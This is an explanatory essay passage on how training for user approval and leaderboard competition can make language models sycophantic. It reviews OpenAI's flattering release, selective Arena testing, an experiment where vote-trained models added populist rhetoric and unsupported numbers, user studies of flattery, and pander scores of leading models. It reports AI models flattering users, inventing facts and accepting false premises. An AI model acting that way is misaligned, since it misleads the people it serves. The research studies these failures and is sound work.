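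A modest shift in the weights of the reward signals can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 5 and 7. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores 5.8 and the flattering one 5.4. If the split is 60% to 40%, the honest answer scores 5.6 and the flattering one 5.8.

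The user test measured approval too, so it was unlikely to show that the model had been trained too heavily for approval. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is evidence that a user test can fail to stop a flattering version. It is weaker evidence that votes created the flattery, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company thought user feedback had probably made the flattery worse, but called this an early assessment.

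In its first statement, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even if the user test went well.

### What leaderboards reward

Public leaderboards can create similar pressure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many variants on Arena before a release and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

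A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to report a higher score, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose each of 27 variants would win exactly half its contests in the long run, and each gets 1,000 votes. Luck alone would typically move a variant's result about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%. The luckiest of the 27 would typically be about twice that far above 50%, so the company would report a win rate of about 53%.

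New votes on the chosen variant would remove this advantage, but not the effect of real differences between the variants. If some of the 27 appeal more to Arena's visitors, choosing the highest-scoring one selects for that appeal, almost purely by vote.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked much lower. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It also rejected the complaint that private testing was unfair, because other developers were free to submit more models. Equal access would make the ranking fairer to developers, but it would also lead more of them to choose their releases by what LMArena's visitors like.

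Data from the site can also help developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that even a limited amount of extra Arena data improved performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of requests. The study concludes that developers are fitting their models to Arena rather than improving them in general. Some of the gain could still help people whose requests resemble those on Arena.

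A leaderboard can partly correct for superficial appeal. Arena has offered a correction for style since 2024, which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. If length were the only such feature, the odds of A beating B would become

e^(r(A) − r(B) + g × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)),

where the fit estimates g, the effect of length, together with the models' scores. Suppose A wins half its contests against B when their answers are equally long, and 62% when its own answer is 200 words longer. The correction attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models the same score.

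This correction works only for features somebody has thought to measure. A program can easily count words and headings, but unearned praise is much harder to count. The correction can also go too far, because some users prefer longer answers for the good reason that they contain more information.

### Training on simulated voters

Commercial developers change many things between versions, so isolating the effect of training for votes takes a controlled experiment. El and Zou (2025) ran one in *Moloch's Bargain*, training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated voters, shoppers and social media users.

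Each election began with the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress. A model wrote two short campaign speeches based on it, with instructions to be as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o mini as different characters, read both speeches, wrote down their thoughts and voted for one. The paper's two sample characters are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

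El and Zou's simpler training method trained the model to imitate the speech that the majority preferred and discarded the other. A second method also trained the model to predict what the voters had written. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new biographies. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained original, and how many of its speeches had two undesirable features.

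| Model | Win rate against the original | Populist speeches | Speeches with unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and thoughts | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, trained on winners and thoughts | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

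The paper's headline result for elections is that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. Llama gained the 4.9 points with the second method. The increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric came from Qwen with the first method, which raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points. El and Zou's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the figures.

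The increases are also relative, and the word "disinformation" suggests something worse than El and Zou measured. They had GPT-4o check each speech for numbers or statistics that weren't in the biography. A speech that invented 20 years of experience would count, but a false accusation without numbers would not. For populism, GPT-4o looked for charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". El and Zou compared 20 of its answers to each question with human judgements, and 18 of each 20 matched.

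For Qwen, the 22.3% increase means about 71 of 1,024 speeches had unsupported numbers, up from 58. Chance could easily produce a difference of 13 speeches. The stronger evidence is that the rate rose for both models under both methods.

But that pattern disappeared when El and Zou described the simulated voters only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by slightly more than before, but unsupported numbers did not increase on average. Populist language increased by 19%, a larger increase than with the original voters. The evidence that training for votes increased populism is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased disinformation.

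Before training, for example, one Llama or Qwen speech called the candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, the equivalent speech attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou count such language as harmful because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, though they accept that populism can reflect what the public really feels.

### How much of the harm came from the votes

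The invented numbers probably did little to win votes. After training, about an additional 1.3% of Llama's speeches contained them. Even if those extra speeches had won every vote instead of half, they would have accounted for less than 0.7 points of the 4.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, so a developer could probably remove the speeches with invented numbers and keep most of the votes. El and Zou suggest checking for such behaviour during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch every problem.

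The experiment compared trained models with untrained ones, so it can't show whether choosing the winners caused the harm. Training a model on its own speeches might also change it, whichever speeches are used. A control would be a model trained the same way on speeches picked at random. If populism increased just as much in that model, the votes would not be the cause.

The simulated voters could also be responsible. GPT-4o mini may favor a certain style of speech more than people do, and real voters may know enough to punish false claims. Unlike the investment game study, El and Zou's study did not test its campaign speeches on real voters.

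In a test of the sales descriptions, 38 people made 925 choices and picked the one by Llama's trained version 56.2% of the time, almost the same as its 55.9% win rate with simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that simulated approval can predict real approval. But the shoppers had no way to check what they read. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

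Other results were less consistent. When the models wrote social media posts about news articles, the share of posts with unsupported numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen under the second method but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Competition for approval can therefore make a model more accurate or less accurate, depending on the model and the audience.

### Whether users want more flattery

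If people preferred ever more flattering chatbots, repeated votes would keep selecting for more flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 people in March 2026. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what tax somebody owed.

For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after a short chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

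The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot reduced it to 0.81, so people moved away from their first inclination despite the flattery. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, almost the same as without a chatbot.

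Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and about 82% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions some things people have overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary version.

Participants liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could be due to chance. They preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by more than 5 percentage points, so quality mattered more to them than extra flattery.

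These results fit a model in which each user has an ideal level of flattery. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot that affirmed people's views was the most popular of three. People may want some affirmation, but no more than current chatbots give them. Repeated votes would then keep flattery near its current level instead of raising it indefinitely.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but 35 were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than models released in 2024, which counts against the idea that competition for users is rapidly making flattery worse.

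However, users' dislike of extra flattery does little to protect them. The more flattering chatbot's advice had less than half the effect of the ordinary one's, yet people rated it only slightly lower. It also made them more certain of their choices than the ordinary chatbot did, even though it seems to have improved their accuracy less. A small improvement in tone or speed could easily outweigh this dislike in a vote.

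The flattering version was also fairly crude, because it followed a one-sentence instruction. Training on millions of ratings might produce flattery that is harder to recognise. The decisions mostly involved small sums or imaginary situations, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when people ask about their politics, their identity or a quarrel with a friend.

### How much leading models pander

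Leading models compete for the same users but differ in how much they pander. *Pander Score* tested 18 models from eight developers on 349 claims about subjects such as health, history and politics. For each claim, two language models wrote 32 messages from imaginary users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view. Two language models acting as judges then estimated how strongly each message and each answer supported the claim.

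The score measures how far a model's answer moves when the user's apparent belief moves. It expresses both movements in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. A score of 0 means the user's belief has no effect on the answer, and a score of 100 means the answer moves as far as the belief does.

Suppose a model would give a claim a 50% chance of being true if the user seemed neutral. One user sounds 20% sure of the claim and another sounds 80% sure. A model with a score of 28 would express about 40% confidence to the first user and 60% to the second. A model with a score of 70 would express about 27% and 73%.

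The table shows the results for six companies' flagship models in August 2026. In the conversational messages, users mostly asked questions. In the instructional ones, they gave the model a task that assumed the claim was true or cast doubt on it.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
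| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

Claude Fable 5's score in conversation was too close to zero to distinguish from no pandering. The order of the models is fairly reliable, because it hardly changed when the researchers used different judges or a different selection of claims. The exact scores are less reliable, because when each judge worked alone, one gave instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other's.

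The low scores show that a chatbot can succeed without pandering much. OpenAI, for instance, considers accuracy, safety and its own rules for good behaviour as well as what users like, and other developers may weigh these differently. The test didn't examine how the companies trained their models, so the scores can't show how much of the difference comes from user approval. Training data, written rules and raters' instructions could all affect the result.

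A low score is also not always good, because a model that never changed its answer would score zero even if it ignored new evidence. The test could not detect this because it left out messages with new evidence. It also covered only single exchanges in English, and a model that keeps its answer in one exchange may change it after a long argument.

Every model pandered more when it had a task to complete. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A good assistant would question that premise if the symptoms suggested otherwise. The researchers left out tasks where going along with the user is harmless, such as writing one side of a debate.

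Selection by approval may make models more likely to accept false premises, because a user may be pleased with a polished report and never learn that its premise was false. A model can correct a false premise and still do the task. When two models were asked to write a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected the number, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

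### When competition between biased systems helps

Competition can also help users, even if every system on offer is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who care about what users end up doing. Its main condition for users to benefit is that some weighted average of the developers' aims is close to the user's own.

Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A, B or C, which would benefit a patient by 5, 8 and 4. Each drug's maker offers an AI adviser. The makers care about patients, but each also gains 6 if the doctor prescribes its own drug.

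| Drug prescribed | Benefit to patient | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker | Value to C's maker | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The makers of A and C would each rather sell their own drug than see the doctor prescribe the best one. But because each maker favours a different drug, the average of the three makers' values is 2 more than the benefit to the patient for every drug, so it ranks the drugs correctly.

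In one version of the model, the doctor tests all the advisers and relies only on the one that gives the best results. If the best adviser on offer would lead the doctor to prescribe A, the maker of B could offer a completely honest one. The doctor would switch to it and prescribe B, which would raise the value to B's maker from 5 to 14. So an outcome in which the doctor prescribes A cannot last.

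Collina and colleagues prove this in general:

1. Suppose the user gets a worse result than a perfectly aligned adviser would provide.
2. Any developer could then win the user by offering that perfectly aligned adviser.
3. If the situation is stable, no developer wants to do this, so every developer values the present result at least as highly as the result of perfect advice.
4. The weighted average of their values must then favour the present result too. But that average matches the user's own aims, so the user can't be worse off, which contradicts the first step.

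If the match is inexact, the user can lose at most twice the error. For example, if benefits range from 0 to 1 and the average is always within 0.05 of the user's aims, the loss is at most 0.1.

Collina and colleagues also study users who consult every adviser before deciding. These users do as well as they would with a perfectly aligned adviser, as long as such an adviser could have shown them the best choice. A related result covers users who choose imperfectly, much like voters in probabilistic voting, but it requires further assumptions about what the users and advisers know.

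These results depend on users being able to tell which adviser leads to the best outcomes. The doctor in the example knows how well patients would do on average with each adviser. Someone who votes after a few seconds doesn't know this, so competition could reward pandering even if the developers' biases cancelled out.

The developers may also share a bias. If they all want users to spend more time with their chatbots, every average of their aims includes that wish, and in the model none of them has a reason to offer a chatbot that keeps conversations short. A real company also earns money from each customer it attracts, so it might have a reason to offer one, but only if customers valued the time they saved.

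Collina and colleagues tested whether combining biased systems can bring them closer to what a person wants. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the person and judged 1,000 moral situations. The biased systems were the same model with up to 100 different wordings of its instructions. Other experiments used people's average film ratings and individual answers to opinion polls as targets. In each case, the best weighted combination came closer to the target than any single system did.

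This supports the main condition, but the researchers could choose the weights because they already had some of the person's answers. Errors from rewordings of one set of instructions may also cancel out more easily than errors from competing companies' models. Barmettler found that leading models agreed with one another on policy questions more often than politicians from the same party did, so a user who consults several models may get the same mistake several times.
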